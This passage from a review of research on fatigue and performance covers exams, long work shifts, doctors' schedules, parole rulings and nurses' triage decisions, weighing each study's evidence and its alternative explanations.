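Accuracy also falls among nine- and ten-year-olds. In slides from July 2025, Brown and colleagues report results from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for fourth-grade pupils that lasts 36 minutes per subject. Pupils in poorer countries did 7% worse on an identical question at the end of the test than at the beginning, compared with 4% worse in richer countries. The gap is smaller in percentage points. Pupils in poorer countries started at just under 40% correct and those in richer countries at about 60%, so both groups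 lost between two and three points.

Longer tests also make people feel more tired, but that need not lower their scores. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue*, Ackerman and Kanfer (2009) had 239 first-year university students each sit three versions of the SAT, an American university entrance test. The versions lasted three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours, and their order varied to cancel out the effect of practice. Reyes cites the experiment as evidence that time on task is a significant cause of mental fatigue.

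In *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, university students took three 100-question course exams and spent about two hours on each. On two of the exams, they did equally well on the first 50 questions and the last 50. On the third, their accuracy rose from 74% in the first half to 79% in the second.

At the average Brazilian rate of decline, students would have scored about four points lower on the second half. With 79 students, a difference of that size is near the limit of what the comparison could detect. The later questions may also have been easier, unless the order varied between students. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every two-hour exam produces a measurable decline, particularly when students have just studied the material.

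### The hour at which a test begins

A pupil who starts a test later in the day has been awake longer, but has not spent longer on the task. Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016), in *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*, measured the effect of a later start using the results of all children in Danish public schools over four school years. The data covered about two million tests taken by children aged 8 to 15, according to HealthDay's *Standardized Test Scores Decline With Each Passing Hour of School*.

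Danish pupils sit the tests on computers. The weekly timetable and the availability of machines determine when each pupil is tested, so stronger pupils cannot choose the morning. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.0%). A break of 20 to 30 minutes raised scores by 1.7% of a standard deviation (1.2% to 2.2%), enough to offset almost two hours' delay.

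These effects are very small, although Gino told HealthDay that testing an average child an hour later had the same effect as ten fewer days of schooling. Reyes estimates that performance falls over a day of the Brazilian exam by about 60% of a standard deviation in students' total scores, or roughly 12% of a standard deviation per hour. The students and tests differ too much to calculate an exact ratio, but the length of continuous testing seems to matter far more than the start time.

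The benefit of breaks complicates the finding, cited by de Jong and colleagues, that only a night's sleep reverses the effect of the time of day. If the Danish decline came entirely from the body clock or from hours awake, half an hour's rest should not offset it. Part of the decline may come from the lessons pupils have already sat through, although a break also lets them eat and move around.

Gino has since faced accusations of data fraud over other studies. On the website Many Co-Authors, where Gino's collaborators explain who handled the data in their joint work, Sievertsen stated in 2023 that Gino never had access to the raw Danish data and took no part in the analysis. The data are official records, which other researchers with access to Statistics Denmark can check.

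### Training endurance in Indian schools

Most of these results come from children and teenagers, and people who are used to concentrating for long stretches may hold up better. Brown and colleagues tested whether practice makes a difference in a study of 1,636 pupils in the first five grades of six private primary schools around Lucknow, in northern India. Most of the pupils came from low-income families. Their classrooms were crowded and noisy, and they rarely worked alone on anything difficult for long.

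The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to one of three groups. One group solved mathematics problems on a tablet, which adjusted the difficulty to each pupil. Another played demanding games, such as mazes and shape puzzles, that contained no words or numbers. The control group had an ordinary study period, in which a teacher put about five problems on the board and let pupils choose whether to attempt them. Sessions ran one to three times a week from August to January, with about 20 minutes of practice in each. By the end, pupils in the two practice groups had done 10 to 20 more hours of concentrated work than those in the control group.

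To measure endurance, the researchers gave all the pupils tests of listening, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each test lasted 12 to 30 minutes, with the questions in random order. In the listening test, pupils heard short stories through headphones and then answered simple questions, such as what colour a dolphin was, by choosing a picture. The recording set the same pace for everyone, so slow pupils could not run out of time.

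Children in the control group were 18 percentage points less likely to answer a given question correctly at the end of the mathematics test than at the beginning. The drop was 6 points in listening and 3 in reasoning. These children lost more accuracy in half an hour of mathematics than the Brazilian candidates lost in a day, so a rate of decline measured in one group on one kind of work can be badly wrong for another.

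Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2025) report in the published version of the study that practice reduced the decline in pupils' performance by 22% relative to the control group. The slides give reductions of 17% for listening, 33% for reasoning and 14% for mathematics. In the 2022 version, the 22% reduction corresponded to a gain of 1.3 percentage points on questions in the second half of a test, and an alternative calculation using the whole test gave a reduction of about 9%. The benefit is well supported, but its size depends on how the researchers measure the decline.

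Two results suggest that the pupils gained endurance and did not just learn the material. Games without words or numbers helped as much as mathematics problems, and neither kind of practice improved accuracy at the start of the tests. If the pupils had become more knowledgeable or confident, they should have done better from the first question. The benefit was still present three to five months after the sessions ended.

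School grades in Hindi, English and mathematics also rose, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Brown and colleagues estimate that less than a third of this improvement came from pupils tiring less during the assessments. They attribute the rest to pupils paying more attention in class and so learning more.

Ordinary schooling can have a similar effect. Using data on 5,300 children aged 9 to 11 in Pakistan, the researchers compared children of the same age who had started school a year apart because their birthdays fell on either side of the admission cutoff. An extra year of school improved endurance by 31%, but only in better schools.

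### Inability or reduced effort

A wrong answer may come from a candidate who can no longer solve the problem or from one who has stopped trying. METR faces a similar uncertainty when its baseliners give up early. Reyes's measure of endurance combines how quickly a student tires with how much tiredness harms the answers, and it cannot separate attention from motivation or persistence.

One way to look for reduced effort is to see whether accuracy still declines when the result matters. PISA scores have little consequence for students, who may lose interest partway through the test. The Brazilian exam largely determines where candidates can study, yet their accuracy still fell by about 16% of its starting level over a day. Indifference to the result is unlikely to explain that decline. But high stakes do not rule out a loss of effort, because a person who wants a good mark may still be unable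 to keep trying equally hard for five hours.

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of motivation by offering prizes in one round of their listening and reasoning tests. Pupils with higher scores could choose from better prizes, ranging from stickers to the toys they most wanted. The offer raised accuracy in the first tenth of the test by 16 percentage points, so pupils had not been doing their best without it.

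The prizes did not slow the decline, however. By one estimate in the 2022 version, they raised accuracy by about 13 points at the beginning of a test but by only about 6 at the end. According to the slides, pupils offered prizes declined faster, although the statistical evidence for this was marginal. The researchers also offered or withheld prizes for a whole grade in a school at a time, so they had far fewer independent comparisons than pupils.

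A prize for the total score did not flatten the curve, which makes indifference less likely as the main cause of the ordinary decline. Brown and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that greater effort early in a task uses up mental resources sooner, in line with the depletion theory of vigilance. Excitement about the prize might also fade within half an hour. The experiment doesn't show whether pupils ran out of capacity or lost enthusiasm.

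Discouragement may also affect accuracy. After a question that most children got wrong, pupils in the control group were about two percentage points less accurate on the next one, even though the questions were in random order. Practice did not reduce this effect, so it does not seem to have made pupils more resilient to setbacks.

In the raw Brazilian results, accuracy appears to rise again towards the end of each testing day, and Reyes notes that other researchers have found the same pattern in the SAT and PISA. This rise is the best hint that candidates hold some effort in reserve. The raw results are not adjusted for question difficulty, so easier final questions could contribute. But if the rise is real, candidates who had worked for hours improved without resting, much as Mackworth's watchers did when the telephone rang. Reyes suggests that people concentrate better when they know that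 little time remains.

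## Long shifts: accidents, output and medical errors by hours worked

Many paid shifts last eight or twelve hours, and American doctors in training have often worked for more than 24 hours at a stretch. The evidence on shifts this long comes from records of accidents, output and medical errors. Most of these records give hours on duty, which measure time on task only indirectly. Researchers also have to separate the effects of fatigue from those of any changes in staffing or type of work during the shift.

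### Accidents by hour on duty

A factory may have fewer accidents in the twelfth hour of work than in the eighth because most people have gone home. Suppose 1,000 people work an eighth hour and have 50 accidents in it over a year, while 200 stay for a twelfth hour and have 20. The number of accidents drops by 60%, but the risk per person doubles, from 5% to 10%. Fatigue could show up in this risk per person still at work, called the hazard rate, even when the number of accidents falls.

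Folkard and Lombardi (2006), in *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries*, combined four datasets that correct for the number of people at work. One covers 160,000 injuries in Sweden, another more than 1.2 million in Germany, and a third more than 2,000 fatal accidents in Germany. The fourth merges several small studies of transport workers. They set the average risk over the first eight hours in each dataset to 1, expressed each hour's risk relative to that average, and averaged the four curves.

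Risk is slightly raised from the second hour to the fifth, and later in the shift it climbs more and more steeply. Shifts of four to nine hours therefore have about the same average risk per hour. Compared with an eight-hour shift, the average is 13% higher for a ten-hour shift and 27.5% higher for a twelve-hour shift.

The average risk over a whole shift understates the risk in its final hours. Twelve hours at an average risk of 1.275 give a total of 15.3. The first eight hours, at an average risk of 1, account for 8 of that, and the last four for the other 7.3. The same calculation for the ten-hour shift gives an average risk of 1.65 for the ninth and tenth hours, which leaves an average of 2.0 for the eleventh and twelfth.

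This explains how the increase for a whole shift can be modest while the increase at its end is much larger. The systematic review *Shift and night work and long working hours* (2011) identified 14 high-quality papers and found that an accident is twice as likely at twelve hours as at eight, according to Occupational Health at Work's *Shiftwork, nightwork and safety* (2011). Folkard and Lombardi's averages imply a similar figure, although the review may draw on some of the same data.

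A separate study by Dembe and colleagues followed more than 12,000 men, who reported over 5,000 work-related injuries and illnesses. Compared with days of eight to ten hours, the risk was 12% higher on days of ten to twelve hours and 29% higher on days of twelve to fourteen. Folkard and Lombardi's curve predicts increases of 13% and 28%.

Even after correcting for headcount, the people who work late may still differ from those who go home. Twelve-hour shifts may also be more common in dangerous jobs, and the last hours of a long shift often fall in the evening or at night. In the studies that Folkard and Lombardi considered best controlled, risk was 15% higher on afternoon shifts and 28% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Part of the rise in risk late in a long shift could therefore come from the time of day.

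Injury records also depend on whether workers report their injuries. At one engineering company, workers reported far fewer injuries at night than by day, although the work appeared equally risky. By day a nurse treated them at the company clinic, but at night they had to go to the security guards at the gate. The number of reports even changed depending on which nurse was on duty.

The early bump, from the second hour to the fifth, is harder to explain. The same pattern appears where people rest every two hours, so a meal break may not be the reason for the drop that follows. Folkard suggests that deliberate attention weakens after the start of a shift, before habit has fully taken over, and a laboratory study gives the idea some support.

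### The half-hour before a break

Accident risk changes much faster between breaks than over a whole shift. Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003), in *Rest breaks and accident risk*, examined three years of accident records from a large engineering company. Employees worked for two hours at a time, with breaks of 15, 45 and 10 minutes in between. Accidents were 2.08 times as frequent in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one (95% confidence interval 1.73 to 2.43). The rise was about the same on day and night shifts, and in each of three two-hour periods.

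Two hours of continuous work therefore raised the risk by about as much as a twelve-hour shift does. If the breaks had done nothing and risk had kept doubling every two hours, it would have reached eight times its starting level after six hours of work. The national statistics show nothing close to that increase, so breaks must undo most of it, which fits the recovery of Mackworth's watchers after half an hour's rest. People may also work slowly for the first few minutes after a break and hurry to finish something before the next one, which might explain some of the pattern.

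Risk also builds up over several days. Folkard and Lombardi found that it was 17% higher on the fourth consecutive day shift than on the first, and 36% higher on the fourth consecutive night shift than on the first, although the trend over day shifts varied between studies. They estimated the risk of a whole working week by adding the separate effects of shift type, shift length, successive shifts and breaks. They estimated that a 48-hour week was 3% riskier than a standard 40-hour week when worked as six eight-hour days, 25% riskier as four twelve-hour days and 55% riskier as four twelve-hour nights.

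Frequent breaks could reverse such rankings. In Folkard and Lombardi's model, five twelve-hour shifts with a break every two hours were safer than six ten-hour shifts with a break every four hours. This estimate extends results from a single engineering company to much longer stretches of work, and they did not recommend the model for general use without further testing.

### Output from a longer week

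Output is easier to study than accidents, because accidents are rare and a factory can count its output every hour. In 1915, when men in the munitions industry commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, the British government set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee to study the effects of long hours. The committee concluded that factories could cut hours substantially without producing less.

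Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, tested that claim with the committee's data. The main set contains 122 weekly records of four groups in one factory, including about 100 women who turned fuze bodies and 56 men who did heavier work on them. The groups' average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week and varied with the military's demand for shells, shortages of raw material, holidays and sickness. Most workers were paid by the piece, and wartime law banned the informal limits on output that workers had often kept to in peacetime.

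Below 49 hours a week, output was proportional to hours. Above 49 it grew more and more slowly, peaked at about 63 hours and then fell. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour week.

A simple curve with these properties is

output = H − (H − 49)² / 28

for weeks of H hours, where H is at least 49 and one unit is the output of an ordinary hour in a shorter week. It is a simplification of Pencavel's estimates, but it shows how the value of an extra hour can differ from average productivity.

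| Hours worked in the week | Total output | Average output per hour | Output gained from a little more time, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 49.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 56 | 54.3 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 63 | 56.0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 70 | 54.3 | 0.78 | −0.50 |

Workers at 63 hours a week still produced 89% of their usual hourly output, so a manager might not realise that the extra time was adding nothing. Extra hours make the rest of the week less productive, which can cancel out what they add or even reduce total output.

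The loss seems to build up more across days than within a single day. Pencavel also analysed hourly output from women who cut shell forgings to length, in shifts with ten and a half hours of actual work. Their hourly output rose for roughly the first five hours and then declined, but they were still producing shells in the final hours. These women mostly worked fewer hours a week than those in the main data, so they may have started each shift fresher.

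Output was also about 10% lower in weeks when people worked Sunday and had no day of rest, with weekly hours held constant. Pencavel estimates that workers produced slightly more in 48 hours over six days than in 70 hours over seven.

Speed and safety do not always change together. The women who cut the forgings alternated weekly between day and night shifts and produced about 9% more per hour at night, but night shifts are the most dangerous according to accident statistics.

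The evidence that output falls above 63 hours is weak, because few of the weekly records are that long. Pencavel concludes more cautiously that output hardly responds to extra hours above 60. The bend also did not appear in every job. Among 43 women whose individual weeks ranged from 25 to 63 hours, output was nearly proportional to hours across the whole range. The data may also understate fatigue, because workers made ill by long hours stayed at home and dropped out of the records.

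### Calls answered in a longer day

Modern office work is less exhausting than lifting artillery shells, and its shifts are usually shorter. In *Working Hours and Productivity*, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) studied 332 employees at a Dutch mobile phone company's call centre across 33,123 individual working days. Most worked part-time, and they averaged 4.6 hours a day on calls. A planning department set their hours based on expected call volume, so they could not easily choose to work longer on days when they felt well.

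Collewet and Sauermann compared each person's short days with the same person's long ones, using an equation of the form

ln(1/T) = β ln(H) + other factors

where T is the average time taken per call and H the hours spent on calls. If β were zero, the number of calls answered would be proportional to hours. They estimated it at about −0.1, which means that 1% more hours produced about 0.9% more calls. Going from four hours to eight would therefore produce 87% more calls instead of 100%, with each call taking about 7% longer. For an average call of 322 seconds, that is an extra 23 seconds.

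Although calls were slower on longer days, their quality did not fall. Slightly fewer customers rang again within a week, and employees less often had to phone customers back to finish a case. Collewet and Sauermann suggest that employees may have learned the day's typical problems, or worked more slowly to improve quality. In the second case, the longer calls would not be evidence of fatigue.

The result also depends on what counts as working time. The decline was smaller when Collewet and Sauermann counted all the time an employee was available for calls, and it disappeared when they counted all time at the workplace, including breaks. They prefer to count only time on calls, because idle time and breaks give people a chance to recover. But they calculated time on calls by multiplying the number of calls by their average length, so a day of difficult calls could raise both the measured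 hours and the time per call even if nobody got tired. They report that employees had little idle time between calls, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

The decline was much larger among employees in their first year. This may be because practice makes the work less tiring, or because people who tire easily leave. The records give only one performance figure a day, so they cannot show at what hour people began to slow down.

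### Randomised trials of doctors' shifts

Hospitals, unlike the factory and the call centre, have assigned hours at random. They did so because the long shifts of doctors in training affect public safety, and experiments on sleep loss had given reason to expect mistakes. But trials of shorter shifts have produced opposite results.

The first, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004), studied interns, doctors in their first year of training, in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Each intern worked a traditional schedule in one unit and a new schedule in the other, with the arrangement set at random. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work and each stayed overnight every third night, working up to 34 hours in a row. On the new schedule, four interns shared the same work and no scheduled shift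 was longer than about 16 hours.

Physicians followed the interns day and night and noted possible mistakes. Two other doctors, who did not know which schedule an intern was on, then judged each incident. An error counted as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule, with its long shifts, than on the new one (136.0 versus 100.1 per 1,000 patient-days). Serious diagnostic errors were 5.6 times as frequent, but there were only 24 on the traditional schedule and three on the new one.

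On the new schedule, the interns also slept 5.8 hours more a week and had less than half as many attentional failures while working on-call nights, according to a companion paper by Lockley and colleagues, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (2004). But the physicians who followed the interns knew the schedule and may have looked harder for mistakes during long shifts. Shift length, weekly hours and sleep also all changed at once, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the benefit.

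Sixteen years later, a larger trial called ROSTERS found the reverse. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) compared two schedules in six US children's intensive care units. The residents (doctors in specialist training) were in their second year or later. Each unit used each schedule for eight months, in random order, after a four-month settling-in period. Observers followed the residents for 72,102 hours.

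| | 2004 trial: long shifts | 2004 trial: shorter shifts | ROSTERS: long shifts | ROSTERS: shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours worked per week | 84.9 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Staffing | 3 interns | 4 interns | 6.7 patients per resident | 8.8 patients per resident |
| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 | 100.1 | 79.0 | 97.1 |

Residents made serious errors at a 23% higher rate per patient-day when they worked shorter shifts. The increase was 53% (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%) after adjustment for differences between hospitals and periods. Results varied widely between hospitals. With shorter shifts, error rates rose at three, did not change at two, and fell by about three quarters at one.

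More fatigue is an unlikely explanation. On the shorter shifts, residents slept almost four hours more a week and did better on tests of alertness. They slept less than four hours in 9% of 24-hour periods, compared with 25% on the long shifts. But the shorter shifts cut their working week by only six and a half hours, a third of the reduction in the Boston trial, so the change had less fatigue to remove.

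### Tired doctors and overloaded wards

The most important difference between the trials is probably staffing. The Boston hospital added a fourth intern when it shortened the shifts, which kept each intern's daily workload constant. In ROSTERS the hospitals organised their own staffing, and the average resident had 31% more patients during the shorter shifts. The heavier workload may have caused more mistakes than the extra rest prevented.

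The ROSTERS team tried to remove the effect of workload statistically. Shorter shifts appeared to cut serious errors by 46% when the researchers treated workload as a continuous number and by 26% when they sorted it into four groups, but to increase errors by 32% when they sorted it into three. The estimate is not reliable, because its direction depends on how workload is grouped. The trial had only six hospitals, and workload and schedule changed together in all of them.

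A simpler comparison also suggests that workload mattered. Errors increased only at the three hospitals where residents already had the most patients, and fell only at the hospital where they had the fewest. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results and treat it as exploratory.

The trials in effect tested different policies. In ROSTERS, hospitals shortened shifts without adding enough doctors, which is realistic but makes the trial a poor test of fatigue. The Boston trial was a better test of fatigue because it held workload steady.

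Errors by other staff also suggest that the change in ROSTERS went beyond the individual resident. Across the whole unit, serious errors rose from 131.5 per 1,000 patient-days with long shifts to 181.3 with shorter ones. Without the residents' errors, the rates were about 52 and 84. A resident's tiredness cannot directly explain errors that involved no resident. In Boston, errors that did not involve interns hardly differed between the schedules.

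Shorter shifts also mean more handovers of patients between doctors. A fully alert doctor can make a serious mistake because a colleague left out an allergy or a test result. The Boston researchers tried to prevent this with a standard form and an hour of overlap every evening, supervised by a senior resident. The interns never fully adopted the form, and some who took over at night did not know the history of patients admitted earlier that day. The interns still made fewer serious errors than on the long shifts.

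Evening handovers increased at all six ROSTERS hospitals, but errors increased at only three, so handovers alone are unlikely to explain the result. Some hospitals may have managed handovers better than others, though the researchers found no clear pattern in the hospitals' procedures to explain the difference.

### Errors that colleagues catch

Supervision can hide a tired doctor's mistakes from any study that counts only harm to patients. One Boston intern ordered ten times the correct dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, but a nurse noticed the error before the patient received the drug. On the traditional schedule, interns made 176 serious errors. Colleagues or safety checks stopped 91 of them before they reached a patient, another 58 reached a patient without causing detectable harm, and 27 caused harm.

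Preventable harm from interns' errors was 27% more frequent on the traditional schedule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to test this reliably, with only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference. Across the two units as a whole, the rate of preventable harm was almost the same on both schedules.

This affects how to interpret two much larger trials, FIRST and iCOMPARE, which counted deaths and complications instead of errors. In 2011 the body that accredits American medical training limited first-year doctors to 16 hours in a row. FIRST randomly assigned 117 surgery programmes either to keep the existing limits or to set shift lengths more freely. iCOMPARE did the same with 63 internal medicine programmes, and all of them kept a maximum of 80 hours a week, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

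FIRST found no significant difference in deaths or serious complications, and iCOMPARE found no change in mortality. After FIRST, the accrediting body again allowed first-year doctors to work shifts of 24 to 28 hours. The same result could also have supported keeping the limits. According to AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, an editorial published with FIRST argued that there was no compelling reason to drop the limits if they did no harm to patients.

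The ROSTERS researchers, several of whom also ran the Boston trial, consider iCOMPARE too small to detect a plausible effect on mortality. They add that neither trial prescribed how hospitals should replace long shifts, and that first-year surgical trainees spend most of their time outside the operating theatre. Allowing programmes to use long shifts is also a weaker test than requiring them. Because colleagues catch so many mistakes, tired interns could make serious errors a third more often without the trials finding extra deaths.

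## Rulings and prescriptions late in a session

Reviewers in the Boston trial could judge whether a dose or a diagnosis was wrong, but parole rulings and prescriptions rarely have a known correct answer. Researchers studying fatigue in these decisions therefore usually measure whether the decisions change during a session, rather than whether they get worse. They are testing for decision fatigue, the idea that making one decision after another tires people, and that tired people fall back on the easiest or safest option.

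### The parole judges

The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges in Israel. Most of the rulings were on requests for parole, and the rest were on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. A judge ruled on 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and for lunch divided the day into three sessions.

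Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65% again after the break. The lowest points are based on few cases, because few sessions lasted that long. Over the first 80% of cases in each session, the approval rate fell by about 45 percentage points.

Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated rulings wear judges down, and that a worn-down judge keeps to the status quo, which is to leave the prisoner in prison. Refusing does seem to be easier, since unfavourable rulings took an average of 5.2 minutes and 47 written words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable ones.

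The researchers also had good answers to the obvious alternative explanations. All eight judges were more likely to grant requests at the start of a session than at the end, and the pattern remained after adjustment for the crime, the time served, previous imprisonments and plans for rehabilitation. Judges decided when to take a break, but they learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, so they could not save promising cases for after lunch. Lawyers waited in a room from which they could not follow the proceedings. Judges did not seem to be filling a daily quota of favourable rulings, since those who had granted many requests that day were more likely to grant the next one.

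The finding became famous as the "hungry judge" effect, but Danziger and colleagues could not tell whether food, rest or a better mood made the difference. They had no direct measure of the judges' mental state. The number of cases since the break predicted rulings better than the number of minutes did, so making decisions may tire judges more than the passage of time does. But cases and minutes rise together so closely that the data can barely separate their effects.

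The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) reports that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardized effect of 1.96. That is nearly three times the average loss of sensitivity in the watch-keeping studies that See and colleagues analysed, although the two measures are not strictly comparable. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued in Nautilus that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect this large and that psychologists should stop citing the finding. He reasoned that if hunger impaired people this badly, everyone would notice the disorder shortly before noon each day. Yet when Danziger and colleagues surveyed 16 members of the parole boards, 15 thought the order of cases made no difference and none recognised the pattern in the data.

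An implausibly large effect suggests that something besides fatigue contributed to the curve, though fatigue may still have had some effect.

### Which prisoners come last

The parole study could not compare the same case early and late, as Reyes did with exam questions, because no prisoner appeared before the same judge at both times. Its conclusion therefore depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits.

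Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in 2011, after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each session. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole. Lawyers with several clients could choose the order of their cases and might begin with the strongest.

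This could produce a falling curve without fatigue. Suppose that, at any time of day, a judge grants 60% of requests from prisoners with a lawyer and 20% of requests from those without.

| Place in the session | Prisoners with a lawyer | Requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 90% | 56% |
| 4–6 | 60% | 44% |
| 7–9 | 30% | 32% |
| 10–12 | 0% | 20% |

The share of requests granted falls by 36 points, from 56% to 20%, although the judge's standards never change. After the break, the judge starts on another prison, prisoners with lawyers come first again, and the share returns to 56%. This is a mixture effect, and it disappears if a researcher looks at prisoners with and without lawyers separately. The curve also cannot fall below the 20% success rate of prisoners without lawyers, so it could approach zero only if they almost never succeeded.

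Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained when they controlled for legal representation. They also said that the order of cases depended on when lawyers arrived, not on the prison, and that few lawyers had several clients on the same day. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) finds the reply inconclusive because it did not state how much smaller the effect became after the adjustment, and because its data on prisons covered only five of the 50 days. Chatziathanasiou also documents why the dispute matters beyond psychology: legal writers often cite the hungry judges as a reason to bring AI into the courtroom.

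### Cases that do not fit before lunch

Even a random order of cases could produce a decline in favourable rulings if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break. To test this, Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires or makes a mistake. The simulation contained 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling. Favourable cases took longer on average, as in the real data. Each session lasted up to an hour, and any case that would have overrun became the first case of the next session.

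When 15 minutes remain, nearly every case fits. With five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Among the cases that the judge can still finish, the favourable share is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

instead of 36%. The long cases that did not fit go to the start of the next session and raise the favourable share there to about 45%. The simulated curve falls steeply within each session and recovers after each break, much like the real one.

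The judge in this simulation needs some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that the real judges had no such information, but Glöckner points out that a thick file or a familiar lawyer might give them enough of a clue. A smaller decline, of about 15 points, appeared even when the simulated judge had no foresight and stopped only after running over time. Trimming the data caused this decline. Danziger and colleagues left out the last 5% of cases in each session because so few sessions ran that long. A case that runs over time is more likely to be a long, favourable one, so trimming removes favourable rulings from the end of the curve.

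Glöckner concludes that time management could explain a fall of 15 to 45 points, depending on how much judges know in advance. Time management does not easily explain why judges were so generous in the first cases of the morning, since they are unlikely to hold cases over from the previous day. The simulation shows that the published curve greatly exaggerates any effect of fatigue, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

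### A second set of parole rulings

Two of the original researchers later helped collect new data from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share of requests granted fell from 60% to around 30% within a session, about half the original decline. Unlike the original study, this one did not trim the ends of sessions, which the researchers suggest may be one reason for the smaller decline.

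The new data weaken the objection about lawyers. Prisoners in the first three places were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later prisoners, and having a lawyer raised the chance of parole by about 18 points. The difference in lawyers would therefore give early prisoners an advantage of only about three points. After adjusting for lawyers and other recorded differences, Meier and colleagues still found that each place later in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 points.

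The researchers also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges postponed long cases until after a break, the first cases of a session should be longer than the rest, but the length of a case hardly varied with its place in the session. The decline shrank but did not disappear when the researchers left out the first three or the last three cases of each session. Time management probably accounts for only part of the pattern.

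How the cases were ordered remains uncertain. In 2011 the researchers wrote that the order depended on when lawyers arrived, yet only about 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer. In 2025 they cited officials who said the prison service set the order at random, with some changes when vans from the prisons were late. Neither account matches what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard heard in their interviews. Without a documented lottery, weaker cases may have tended to come later for reasons missing from the files.

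### Stricter rulings and worse rulings

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, judges may not have become less accurate. Suppose a judge releases 60 of the first 100 prisoners and 30 of the last 100. If 60 in each group deserve release, the judge wrongly keeps at least 30 of the later prisoners in prison. But if only 30 in each group deserve it, the judge wrongly releases at least 30 of the earlier prisoners and may make no mistakes with the later ones. In terms of signal detection theory, judges may adopt a stricter criterion without getting any worse at telling good candidates for parole from bad ones. In the original study, nearly half of the refusals set a date for another review, typically about a month later, so many were postponements.

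Meier and colleagues also had data on which prisoners had returned to prison by about 2013. Being heard one place later in a session raised a prisoner's chance of returning by roughly one percentage point. They conclude that early release reduces reoffending, which would mean that the additional refusals late in a session increased it.

The same result would appear if riskier prisoners tended to come later, because they would get parole less often and reoffend more often even if judges never tired and parole had no effect on reoffending. Meier and colleagues found no clear difference between early and late prisoners on 11 of the 12 characteristics they checked, all except legal representation. They estimate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as recorded ones to explain the results. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule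 it out, as random assignment would have.

### The theory of a depleted will

Danziger and colleagues based their interpretation on ego depletion, the theory that decisions and acts of self-control draw on a shared mental resource, so that effort on one task leaves less for the next. Replications have not found an effect nearly large enough to explain the parole rulings. In 2016 Hagger and Chatzisarantis reported that a test by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found a standardized effect of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier reanalysis of published experiments, corrected for journals' preference for positive results, gave estimates between −0.10 and 0.25. Glöckner, who cites both, allows that a day in court may be more draining than a laboratory task. These results are evidence against one explanation of decision fatigue, but they do not show that performance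 holds steady during hours of the same work.

### Prescriptions and telephone calls

Medicine has many similar findings. Linder and colleagues reported in 2014 that doctors prescribed antibiotics more often to patients they saw later in the day. The usual interpretation is that a tired doctor finds it easier to write a prescription than to explain why the patient doesn't need one. But appointment time is a poor measure of fatigue, because afternoon patients may differ from morning patients. A higher prescribing rate also doesn't by itself show that the extra prescriptions were mistakes.

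Fatigue supposedly makes judges refuse requests and doctors grant them. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) object that researchers can use fatigue to explain almost any trend once they have seen it. They therefore fixed their predictions and methods before they had access to the data. One of the team, Emil Persson, had earlier reported apparent decision fatigue at an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day shift.

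The new study covered 231,076 calls that 174 nurses handled for a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses use a five-point scale to rate how urgently a caller needs to see someone in person. Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, to be safe, and would more often give their own usual rating for the caller's type of complaint.

Their main comparison used the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for little more than half an hour and handled about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in a practically random order, so neither had more serious cases. The morning nurses' ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher (95% credible interval −0.002 to 0.10), and the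 two groups were about equally likely to give their usual rating.

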